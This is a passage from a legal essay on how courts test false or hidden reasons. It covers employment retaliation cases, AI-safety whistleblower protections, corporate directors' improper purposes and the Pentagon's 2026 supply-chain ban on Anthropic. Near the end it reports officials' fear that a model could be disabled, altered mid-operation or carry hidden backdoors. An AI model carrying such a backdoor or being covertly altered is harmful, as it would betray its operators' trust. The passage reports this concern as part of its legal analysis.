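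- The timing is suspicious. In *Mickey v. Zeidler Tool & Die* (2008), a company fired a man on the day it learned of his discrimination complaint, and the Sixth Circuit let his retaliation claim go ahead. A long gap has the opposite effect. The Supreme Court held in *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001) that 20 months between a complaint and a transfer suggested no connection at all.
- The employer treats similar people differently. In *McDonald v. Santa Fe Trail Transportation* (1976), a company accused three workers of stealing antifreeze from a shipment. It fired the two white workers and kept the Black one, and the Supreme Court allowed the white workers to sue for race discrimination.
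- The employer departs from its own procedures. In *Rudin v. Lincoln Land Community College* (2005), the Seventh Circuit sent a rejected applicant's case to trial, partly because the college had not followed its own hiring rules.

Each of these can have an innocent explanation. A manager may mention only one reason at the dismissal out of kindness and give a lawyer the full list later, and an employer may skip its usual procedure because the misconduct was serious. Courts have sometimes taken each item separately, found an innocent explanation for it and dismissed the case. Constangy's *The erosion of McDonnell Douglas* describes a late 2025 ruling in which the Eleventh Circuit said that judges must weigh such evidence together. That seems right, since four coincidences are much less likely than one. Roberts reasoned similarly in the census case.

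### Honest mistakes and biased colleagues

A false reason is not a pretext if the employer believed it. In *Kariotis v. Navistar* (1997), a company suspected that a secretary on leave after knee surgery was exaggerating her disability, had her filmed, and fired her for fraud without asking her doctor. The Seventh Circuit thought the company might well have been wrong and had investigated poorly. It still ruled for the company because she had not shown that the managers didn't believe the reason they gave.

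This honest-belief defence fits the definition of pretext, but it protects employers who investigate badly. The Sixth Circuit therefore also requires the employer to have reasonably relied on the particular facts it had at the time (*Smith v. Chrysler*, 1998).

The defence can also fail when the decision-maker was honest but somebody else was not. Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and army reservist, and two of his supervisors resented the time he spent on military duty. One put a disciplinary warning in his file, and the other then reported that he had broken its terms. The hospital's head of personnel, who did not share their hostility, reviewed the file and fired him.

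In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer is liable if a biased supervisor does something intended to get an employee punished, and that act is a proximate, or sufficiently direct, cause of the punishment. The final decision-maker's own inquiry did not by itself free the hospital from liability. Lawyers call this "cat's paw" liability, after a fable in which a monkey tricks a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire. The rule resembles the British decision in *Jhuti*, but American employees use *Staub* in ordinary cases as well as extreme ones.

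### When the lawful reason is partly true

In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), the Supreme Court heard a case in which the employer had admitted to two motives. Fred Doyle, an untenured teacher, had phoned a radio station about a proposed dress code for teachers. He had also made obscene gestures at students. When the school board declined to renew his contract, he asked why, and it cited both the call and the gestures. The Constitution protected the call but not the gestures.

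The Court set out the now-standard form of the same-decision test. Doyle had to show that the call was a "motivating factor" in the decision. The board could then win by showing it would have let him go anyway. The Court worried that without this second stage, a bad teacher could save his job by doing something controversial and constitutionally protected shortly before the board met. Doyle lost when lower courts applied the test.

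One drawback is that the board's candor worked against it. If it had mentioned only the gestures, its stated reason would have been true and adequate, and Doyle would have had to find the other motive himself. Testing only whether the stated reason is false works badly against such half-truths.

Legislatures and courts have since adopted different versions of the test for different claims.

| Claim | What the employee must prove | What happens if the employer would have done the same anyway |
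|---|---|---|
| Age discrimination | Age made the difference to the decision | The employee loses |
| Race or sex discrimination under Title VII | An unlawful motive played some part | The employee can win a ruling and legal fees, but not damages or the job back |
| Protected speech by a public employee (*Mt. Healthy*) | The speech was a substantial or motivating factor | The employer wins if it proves this on the balance of probabilities |
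| Financial whistleblowing (*Murray v. UBS*) | The report was a contributing factor | The employer wins only with clear and convincing evidence |

The last row comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting fraud at Enron. Trevor Murray analysed mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his research, and UBS fired him soon afterwards. The bank said it was cutting staff because of financial difficulties. A jury sided with Murray, but an appeals court said he also had to prove that UBS acted with "retaliatory intent".

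The Supreme Court unanimously held in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that a whistleblower has to show only that the report contributed to the employer's decision, not that the employer was hostile. A manager could therefore break the law even by moving an employee out of kindness, thinking that someone who worries about compliance would be happier elsewhere. In 2025, the appeals court ordered a new trial over the wording of the jury instructions.

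This standard removes most of the difficulty that Hicks faced for a whistleblower, who doesn't have to prove that the stated reason is false. If poor performance and the report both played a part in the dismissal, the employer has to show with strong evidence that it would have dismissed the employee for poor performance alone.

### Judges who want to drop the test

Many judges have criticized the *McDonnell Douglas* test, and two justices did so when the Supreme Court unanimously decided *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that Ohio's youth prison department had denied her a promotion and then demoted her because of her sexual orientation. A lesbian woman got the promotion, and a gay man got Ames's old job. Lower courts rejected her claim at the test's first step because she had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that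 the department was the unusual employer that discriminates against a majority. The Supreme Court held that Title VII sets the same standard for everyone.

Thomas, joined by Gorsuch, went further and questioned the whole three-step test, noting that it appears nowhere in the statute. The Court designed it for trials before a judge, but lower courts now mostly use it at summary judgment, when a judge can end a case without a trial if no important fact is in genuine dispute. An employee at that stage should only have to show that a jury could reasonably find for her, and Thomas thought the test's language made her prove too much. The test also fits badly with Title VII's mixed-motives rule, under which an employee can win even if the employer's stated reason was partly true.

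The complaint has an unusual mix of supporters. Leigh Anne St. Charles, who represents workers, told Bloomberg Government in *Workers Chip Away at Decades-Old Workplace Bias Test in Courts* that a "single-minded focus on pretext" hurts plaintiffs because it confines them to attacking the employer's explanation when other evidence of discrimination may be stronger. *Stripping Title VII Down to Its Bare Essentials* (2025) predicts that if the Court abandoned the test, judges would dismiss far fewer cases before trial, and more would settle or go to a jury.

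The Supreme Court has so far declined to act. It refused to hear *Huber v. Westar Foods* on 8 December 2025 (SCOTUSblog, 2025, lists the questions presented) and *Licinio v. New York*, without comment, on 12 January 2026 (Employment Law Worldview, *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation*, 2026). According to the Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that supported Julio Licinio, his evidence included suspicious timing, a record free of earlier performance problems, and an admission by a university representative about why he lost his job, but his case never reached a jury. In April, a *Reply Brief* (2026) in another case asked the Court to reconsider the test.

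The figures suggest that employees struggle to win under the present rules. Kevin Clermont and Stewart Schwab (2009), in *Employment Discrimination Plaintiffs in Federal Court*, found that plaintiffs won 15% of the employment discrimination cases that federal courts decided between 1979 and 2006, compared with 51% of other civil cases. Employers who appealed after losing at trial got the result reversed about 41% of the time, while employees who did so succeeded about 9% of the time.

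Laura Beth Nielsen, Robert Nelson and Ryon Lancaster (2010), in *Individual Justice or Collective Legal Mobilization?*, followed a sample of discrimination suits filed between 1988 and 2003. About half settled early, only about 6% went to trial, and employees won roughly a third of those trials. Some of the settlements were presumably partial victories, and employers have a reason to settle the strongest claims, so these figures don't measure how many employers gave false reasons. They are also too old to reflect any recent change in the courts.

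### People who raise safety concerns at AI companies

Reeves alleged age discrimination, which is illegal, but an AI developer's employee who warns about a dangerous model may not be protected. Building a risky model is often legal, and many whistleblower laws protect only people who report a breach of law. California's general whistleblower statute, for example, covers employees who reasonably believe they are disclosing a legal violation. Its standard of proof is generous to those employees, because the state's supreme court held in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that their claims follow the contributing-factor standard and not *McDonnell Douglas*.

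California extended this protection to some AI safety staff in SB 53, a 2025 law that also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Its whistleblower provisions, in force since January 2026, forbid developers of the models that require the most computing power from retaliating against certain employees or silencing them by contract. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer is breaking SB 53 or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a specified kind.

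Once the employee shows that their report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who used it.

SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It may not cover a contractor, or an engineer on another team who discovers a danger. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the relevant authority, but not social media posts or documents sent to outside researchers.

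There is no equivalent federal law. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would protect people who report security lapses or dangers to public safety, even where no law has been broken. A worker who proved retaliation could get the job back with double back pay. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the Senate Judiciary Committee says 22 groups have endorsed the bill, and Grassley argues that AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements deter people from speaking out. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026).

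#### Leopold Aschenbrenner and OpenAI

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team for controlling future AI systems, in April 2024. The Information reported at the time that the company had accused him of leaking. That June, Aschenbrenner said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. He said he sent the memo to board members after a security incident, and the company gave him a formal warning for doing so.

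He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, which he described as normal practice. He also said OpenAI told him the security memo was why he was being fired rather than just warned. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

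No court has decided who is right, but the employment cases show which facts would matter. If sharing such documents was normal, Aschenbrenner would want examples of colleagues who had done it and kept their jobs. OpenAI could point out that, according to The Information, it dismissed a second researcher over alleged leaks at the same time. That would help OpenAI but not be conclusive, since Sanderson had also fired Reeves's manager and still lost. Under the honest-belief defence, it might be enough that OpenAI's managers sincerely thought the document contained confidential information.

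The remark about the memo would be the most important evidence if he could prove that somebody made it. It would be direct evidence of motive, so he wouldn't need the three steps. It would also be strong evidence on the same-decision test, because it implies that without the memo he would have received only a warning.

He might still have had no claim, because neither AI-specific measure existed in 2024. The federal bill would clearly cover a memo about weak security. SB 53 might not, unless he could connect the theft of secrets to one of the catastrophic risks it lists.

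#### Devin Kim and xAI

Devin Kim, an engineer who worked on xAI's chatbot Grok, sued the company and its parent SpaceX in a California court in June 2026. He says the company's leaders targeted him because of his efforts to add guardrails to Grok (Dunya News, *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*, 2026). He now runs a think tank on AI safety (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026).

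The complaint says that Kim repeatedly objected to the low priority xAI gave to safety. He feared that Grok could encourage discrimination and help spread information about weapons of mass destruction, according to *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026). Kim says xAI fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to top management. Ferra.ru's *Инженера компании Маска уволили за предупреждение о риске ИИ* (2026) reported this allegation and said the companies had not commented.

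The timing would help Kim if he can show that the people who fired him knew about the presentation. The planned presentation proves little if they had already decided to dismiss him for something else, the kind of situation the Supreme Court addressed in *Breeden*. A court might also treat his two concerns differently. SB 53 lists help with weapons of mass destruction among its catastrophic risks but does not cover discriminatory chatbot output. In any case, it took effect months after he left. Under California's older statute, he would have to show that he reasonably believed he was reporting something illegal.

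## Corporate law and boards that act for a hidden purpose

In October 1971, dissident shareholders of Chris-Craft Industries, a Delaware company, notified federal regulators that they would try to vote out its directors at the next annual meeting. The company's bylaws set the meeting for 11 January. Two days after the notice, the directors amended the bylaws to move the meeting to 8 December. They also refused to hand over a list of shareholders and hired two firms to solicit votes, so their opponents had little chance of mounting a campaign in time.

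In *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries, Inc.* (1971), the directors had moved the company's annual meeting from its January date. Delaware law let them do so, and management gave business reasons for the change. The trial judge rejected those reasons but thought the dissident shareholders had sued too late, although they had gone to court within a week of hearing about the change. Two of the three justices of the Delaware Supreme Court concluded that the directors had acted to keep themselves in office and obstruct a legitimate challenge. Management argued that it had complied strictly with the statute, but Justice Daniel Herrmann answered that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible". The majority also disagreed with the trial judge about the delay and restored the January date.

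The directors lost because of their purpose, not because they explained it badly. Agencies must give reasons for what they do, but company directors usually don't have to. Directors do have a duty to use their powers loyally, and a false reason matters mainly as evidence that they breached that duty. Courts treat an employer's false reason in much the same way when a worker alleges discrimination.

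### When courts ask directors for reasons

When a shareholder challenges an ordinary decision, such as closing a factory or buying a rival, courts apply the business judgment rule. They presume that the directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless the shareholder rebuts this presumption, a court will uphold the decision if any rational business purpose could explain it, even one the directors never stated. Under the *Chenery* rule, by contrast, a court can uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted.

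Judges defer partly because they are poorly placed to second-guess business decisions, and partly because directors who feared liability for honest mistakes would avoid worthwhile risks. Shareholders also have other remedies, since they can sell their shares or vote for new directors. *Schnell* came out as it did because a board that interferes with elections removes one of the grounds for deferring to it.

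The presumption no longer applies if a shareholder shows that directors had a personal stake in the decision, acted in bad faith or were grossly careless about informing themselves. The directors must then usually prove "entire fairness", meaning that both the process and the price were fair. A 2025 statute exempts many conflicted deals from this test, generally if informed and disinterested directors or shareholders approve them. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld those provisions in February 2026, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026).

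### From *Unocal* to *Coster*

Directors who resist a takeover may sincerely think the bidder would ruin the company, but they also stand to lose their jobs. In *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court therefore required such directors to show that they had reasonable grounds for believing the company was in danger and that their response was reasonable in relation to that danger.

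*Blasius Industries v. Atlas Corp.* (1988) dealt with directors who had an honest reason for interfering with a vote. Atlas's board had seven directors but could have up to fifteen. Blasius asked its fellow shareholders to expand the board to fifteen and elect eight new directors, who would have formed a majority. The existing directors responded by adding two seats and filling them with people friendly to management.

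Chancellor William Allen accepted that the directors of Atlas had given their real reason and were not trying to save their positions. Blasius wanted the company to borrow heavily to pay shareholders cash up front, and the directors believed this might bankrupt it. Allen wrote that if the policy dispute had been a pretext for selfish entrenchment, he would not have needed to inquire further. He still ruled against the directors, because a board that acts mainly to stop shareholders from electing a new majority needs a "compelling justification", and in his view a belief that it knows better than the shareholders is not one.

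Later judges found the *Blasius* test hard to use. Once a court demanded a compelling justification, the board nearly always lost, so judges who thought a board had behaved reasonably tended to find that the test did not apply. In *Coster v. UIP Companies, Inc.* (2023), the Delaware Supreme Court combined *Schnell*, *Blasius* and *Unocal* into one test.

The case concerned a Washington, D.C., property services company. Marion Coster had inherited half of it from her husband, a co-founder, and Steven Schwat owned the other half. In 2018 they deadlocked over electing directors, which left Schwat and two executives in control of the board. Coster asked a court to appoint a custodian with full authority over the company.

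The board then sold a one-third stake to Peter Bonnell, one of the two executives, for $41,289.67. The sale cut Coster's share from a half to a third, broke the deadlock and ended her request for a custodian. The board had valued all the company's shares at $123,869, assuming they carried no control. Coster had earlier presented a valuation of $7.3 million.

The trial judge upheld the sale as entirely fair. On appeal in 2021, the Supreme Court said that a fair price was not enough and sent the case back for the judge to examine the directors' purpose. The judge then found that the directors had wanted to weaken Coster's bargaining position, but also to reward and keep Bonnell, as they had long promised. They also feared that appointing a custodian would let investors cancel contracts the company depended on. The Supreme Court accepted these findings in 2023 and ruled against Coster.

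Under the test from the case, a board that interferes with an election of directors, or with a vote in a contest for control, must prove two things.

1. It faced a threat to an important corporate interest. The threat must be "real and not pretextual", and the directors' motives must not be selfish or disloyal.
2. Its response was reasonable and went no further than necessary. It must not have deprived shareholders of a vote or coerced them into voting a particular way.

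This is about the closest thing in Delaware law to a duty to give the real reason. The directors carry the burden of proof, and the court must consider pretext directly. In the census case, by contrast, the challengers had to overcome the presumption of regularity.

The outcome was nevertheless generous to the board. The court had only excerpts from the contracts that appointing a custodian would supposedly have put at risk, and it relied on testimony about them from Bonnell, who had bought the shares. Coster argued that the directors could simply have opposed the appointment and told the court about the contracts. The Delaware Supreme Court answered that they did not have to take that risk. It also let the sale stand although some of the directors' purposes were, in the trial judge's word, "problematic".

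The second part of the test may do more to expose pretexts than the first. A court can compare what a board did with what the threat it describes would have required, without deciding what anyone was thinking. In *Pell v. Kill* (2016), for example, a board facing an election contest cut the number of seats up for election from three to one, which guaranteed that the existing majority would survive. The directors said this would save money and make the board more efficient. The judge did not accept those justifications and blocked the plan.

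### The business purpose test that Delaware abandoned

For six years Delaware also required a majority shareholder to have a valid business purpose for a freeze-out, a merger that forces the minority to give up their shares for cash. The Delaware Supreme Court imposed this requirement in *Singer v. Magnavox* (1977), and *Corporate Law* (Campbell, 1978) examined it. In *Tanzer v. International General Industries* (1977), the court said that the parent company's own business purpose was enough. The parent in that case wanted to make its borrowing easier.

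The court dropped the business purpose requirement in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal Companies owned just over half of UOP and bought out the other shareholders for $21 a share. Two Signal executives who also sat on UOP's board had used UOP's information to prepare a study, which concluded that buying at any price up to $24 would be good for Signal. They never showed the study to UOP's independent directors. The court held that Signal had not dealt fairly with the minority shareholders. It also decided that the business purpose requirement gave them no meaningful protection beyond fairness review and a more flexible method of valuing their shares.

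*Weinberger* suggests that a duty to state a purpose does little to restrain a board with good lawyers. A parent company that wants to own all of a subsidiary can almost always point to lower costs, simpler accounts or cheaper loans, and some of these reasons will be true. UOP's minority shareholders needed to know the $24 figure, but even a flawless statement of business purpose could have left it out. On this view, requiring disclosure of the important facts protects an overseer more than requiring a stated motive.

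But that is one court's judgment of its own test, and other states disagreed. The highest court in Massachusetts kept a business purpose requirement and enforced it in 1986 against the controlling owner of the New England Patriots football team, who had forced out the minority shareholders so that he could use the team's income to repay his personal debts. A purpose test can evidently work when the controlling shareholder's finances reveal the purpose.

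### False reasons in a request for votes

Directors have to be careful about the reasons they give when they ask shareholders to vote. Federal securities law prohibits materially false statements in a proxy solicitation, the document in which a board asks shareholders for authority to cast their votes. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether directors could break that rule by misstating their own reasons.

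A company that owned 85% of a Virginia bank wanted to buy out the remaining shareholders at $42 a share. The bank's directors recommended the deal, saying they had approved it because it gave those shareholders an opportunity to achieve a "high" value. Sandberg, a minority shareholder, said the directors had not believed this and had supported the deal because they wanted to stay on the board. A jury agreed that the statement was misleading, found that her shares had been worth $60 each, and awarded her the difference.

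The directors argued that a reason is too vague and private for a court to call it false. Justice David Souter rejected this argument. He wrote that a statement of reasons is factual in two ways, because it describes both why the directors acted and the subject of their decision. Minutes and the directors' other statements may show what they thought, and the bank's assets and prospects may show whether $42 was a high price. Sandberg had produced evidence that the directors' figures ignored the increased value of the bank's property. She had also shown that the buyer dominated the market whose prices the directors used for comparison.

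The Court then held that a shareholder cannot win by proving only that directors disbelieved what they said or hid their motive. The statement must also mislead about its subject. Suppose $42 had been an excellent price, but the directors recommended it solely to keep their seats. Their account of their motive would have been false, but no shareholder could have sued under this rule. The deputy mayor who repairs real potholes to reward her boss's supporters would be safe for the same reason.

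Souter worried that shareholders would otherwise file weak suits based only on speculation about motives, hoping that companies would settle to avoid the cost of searching through files. He also thought the limit would exclude few good claims, because a hidden motive would rarely come with an otherwise accurate statement. The census case suggests that this combination may be more common than he thought. The difference between the two rulings makes some sense, because Ross had a legal duty to explain his decision and the census plaintiffs wanted a new decision instead of damages.

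Sandberg still lost, for an unrelated reason. The majority owner had enough votes to approve the merger without her, so five of the nine justices held that the false statement had not caused a loss she could recover under federal law.

### Mixed purposes in English law

In English company law, the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to "only exercise powers for the purposes for which they are conferred", a rule that covers all their powers. Lord Sumption explained in the UK Supreme Court's *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (2015) that the rule concerns acts that fall within the wording of a power but that directors do for an improper reason, so a court has to examine the directors' state of mind. The rule applies even to directors who honestly believe they are helping the company.

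*Howard Smith v. Ampol Petroleum* (1974) shows how a court can examine the state of mind of directors who have taken legal advice. The Privy Council heard the case on appeal from New South Wales. The directors of a company called Millers favoured a takeover bid, but two shareholders who together held a majority opposed it. The directors issued enough new shares to the bidder to reduce the two shareholders' combined holding to a minority. Their lawyers had told them that they could properly issue shares only to raise capital, and the directors said that this was their sole purpose. The company did need money, and the directors had matched the size of the issue to the amount it needed.

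The judge did not believe the directors. The company's need for capital was urgent but not yet critical, and it normally borrowed money instead of selling shares. He concluded that the directors mainly wanted to weaken the two shareholders, and the Privy Council agreed. Lord Wilberforce said that a court could look objectively at how pressing the supposed need was, especially if the directors had responded to it in an unusual or extreme way. The directors' stated reason was plausible, partly true and prepared with legal help, but it failed because their conduct did not fit it. The case is the strongest answer to the pessimism of *Weinberger*, although it took a 28-day trial and the cross-examination of four directors.

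In *Eclairs*, the oil and gas company JKX feared that two shareholders, who together held 39% of its shares, were trying to gain control cheaply. JKX's articles of association, its internal rules, let the board suspend the voting rights of shareholders who failed to answer questions about who had an interest in their shares. The board asked the two shareholders such questions and had reasonable cause to think their answers were false. It suspended their votes days before an annual meeting where they planned to oppose several resolutions.

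Six directors testified about their motives. The trial judge found that one had mainly wanted the information, and another had given equal weight to getting the information and to stopping the two shareholders from voting. The other four had mainly wanted to get the resolutions through. All of them had meant to benefit the company. The UK Supreme Court unanimously set the suspensions aside because the board had this power in order to obtain information, not to influence votes.

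The justices did not settle what should happen when directors have both proper and improper purposes. English courts had usually looked for the primary purpose. Sumption, supported by one colleague, thought this could lead judges to measure how strongly each director felt about each consideration. He preferred to ask whether the board would have made the decision without the improper purpose, which is in effect the same-decision test.

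Lord Mance doubted that this would be easier. Directors' messages at the time may well reveal their main purpose, but people seldom write down what they would have done in different circumstances. He thought a court should be cautious about believing such a record if it was made on a lawyer's advice. He also wanted to hear argument about how certain a court should be that the directors would have decided the same way. He and the other two justices left the question open.

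The choice could have changed the result. The trial judge thought it "virtually inevitable" that JKX's directors would have suspended the votes even if their only aim had been to obtain information. But the company had not argued this at trial. It had maintained throughout that defeating the two shareholders was a proper purpose, so the judge refused to let it change its case at the end.

### Getting evidence from the company

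Shareholders can rarely prove a hidden purpose without the company's documents. Section 220 of Delaware's company law lets them inspect a company's "books and records" before they sue if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. They need only a "credible basis" for their suspicions, which is the lowest standard of proof in Delaware. According to Perkins Coie, judges encouraged shareholders to inspect records first and were more likely to dismiss the complaints of those who did not.

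Before 2025, the statute did not define "books and records" in any detail. Courts sometimes ordered companies to produce emails and texts, as in *KT4 Partners v. Palantir* (2019), though Morris James (2026) describes such orders as the exception. Delaware's legislature narrowed the inspection right in March 2025. Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025) explains that the new rules apply to demands made after 17 February 2025.

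| Type of record | What a shareholder must now show |
|---|---|
| Listed formal records, including board minutes, materials given to the board and directors' independence questionnaires | A proper purpose, a reasonably specific request and a connection between the two |
| Substitutes for certain formal records that the company does not have | The above, and that the substitutes are necessary and essential to the purpose |
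| Anything else, including most emails and texts | The above, and a compelling need, with clear and convincing evidence that the particular records are necessary and essential |

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *City of Pontiac Police and Fire Retirement System v. Dayforce, Inc.* (2026) shows how much the last row can matter. Thoma Bravo, a private equity firm, agreed to buy the software company Dayforce for about $12.3 billion. Dayforce told its shareholders that none of its executives had discussed future employment with the buyer before the deal was signed. The day after the announcement, its chief executive, David Ossip, posted, "This will continue to be fun!!" News articles quoted him as saying, "I'm going nowhere." Communications from the sale process showed that Thoma Bravo wanted to keep the existing managers.

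The shareholders suspected that Ossip had known he would keep his job, which might have given him a personal reason to favour this buyer. In August 2026, a magistrate agreed that they had a credible basis to investigate. She ordered Dayforce to hand over financial forecasts that its board had reviewed, but not emails or other informal messages about Ossip's future. She thought the formal records were enough to frame the issue, even if they might not settle when or how anyone had decided on his role. She also refused to order informal records of private board sessions that had no separate minutes, because the shareholders had not proved that such records existed or were essential. Either side could ask a judge to review her report.

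A board that wants to hide its purpose will presumably keep it out of the minutes, so the new rules limit shareholders' access to the documents most likely to reveal it. A shareholder would now need clear and convincing evidence to obtain the corporate equivalent of Ross's email to his staff, and often could not produce that evidence without the email.

Other rulings have helped shareholders somewhat. In *Moran v. Unation* (December 2025), a magistrate granted nearly all the records a shareholder wanted, including some in the most protected category. JD Supra's *Court of Chancery Issues First Decision* explains that the court took the shareholder's allegations as true because the company had failed to appear. In March 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Paramount Global v. Rhode Island* that shareholders can support their suspicions with sufficiently reliable hearsay and, in exceptional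 circumstances, with evidence that emerged after their demand (A&O Shearman, *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules*, 2026). The vote was three to two (Akin, *Delaware Supreme Court Signals Flexibility In Section 220 Actions*, 2026). The decision makes it easier to establish a credible basis, which the Dayforce shareholders did without its help.

Shareholders whose lawsuit survives a motion to dismiss can still demand emails and question directors under oath, but the 2025 changes make it harder to gather enough evidence to get that far. Section 220 also doesn't help most outsiders. Grant & Eisenhofer's *Books and Records* explains that the right belongs to a company's stockholders or, in a corporation without stock, to its members. A nonprofit whose board controls an AI company may have neither.

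## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon barred the AI developer Anthropic from its supply chain, saying the company might tamper with its own software. Anthropic sued, arguing that the real reason was its public criticism of the government. A trial judge in California agreed with the company in August. A month later a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in a parallel case. Both statutes the Pentagon used require written findings, so the judges had an official explanation to test, whereas company directors can often stay silent about their reasons.

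### From contract talks to a ban

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the blacklisting. In it, Judge Rita Lin relied mostly on facts that neither side disputed. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

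Anthropic's terms had always prohibited military use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. But the company could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon's negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

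The argument became public in January. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, and Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies, or he might declare it essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

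Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal". He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and called the decision final.

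The paperwork came afterwards. Michael's four-page memo explaining the risk is dated Monday 2 March. On 3 March Hegseth made formal determinations against Anthropic under 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. The company received notice on 4 March and filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

### The government's stated reasons

In his memo, Michael described a business negotiation that had turned into an "unacceptable national security threat". He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms that restricted the Pentagon more than the law did, and again when it asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He said the company then began using the talks for publicity and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Finally, he wrote, its leaders questioned a use of Claude during active military operations that the existing contract clearly allowed.

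Michael feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. The Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

The Pentagon's case doesn't have to depend on an intent to sabotage. The America First Policy Institute, the think tank behind the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier can create an operational risk without such intent, because it can withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology. A commander who can't tell whether a tool will work when needed has a real problem, but it's harder to say whether Congress wrote the supply chain laws to solve it.

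### Two statutes and two courts

Congress enacted the first of the two laws, section 3252, in 2010 to protect military systems from hackers and tampered components. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The second, section 4713, dates from 2018 and has a broader definition, which the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) quotes as covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" information technology. Under both laws, the agency must determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

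Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, may hear challenges to a section 4713 decision. Jones Walker explains that the rest of the dispute went to Lin as an ordinary civil action. She therefore reviewed Trump's directive, Hegseth's directive and the section 3252 designation, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under section 4713.

On 26 March, Lin blocked all three actions before her with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending a full decision, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit judges contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict".

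### Lin's finding of retaliation

Lin's final ruling came on 27 August. On the First Amendment claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a "substantial motivating factor" in those actions. The burden then shifted to the government under the same-decision test. Lin stressed that the government had to show what it would have done, not just what it could have done.

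The government did not contest the deterrent effect, but it argued that a company's statements about its own contract negotiations are not protected speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic was discussing the proper limits on the government's use of advanced AI, not just the price or length of a contract.

The officials' own words were her best evidence of motive. Hegseth had complained of Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". In the memo, Michael cited Anthropic's decision to "publicly spat" with the Pentagon as a reason to distrust the company. Reeves's lawyers had to infer his employer's motive largely from the weakness of its story about the time sheets, whereas here the official explanation included a complaint about the company's speech.

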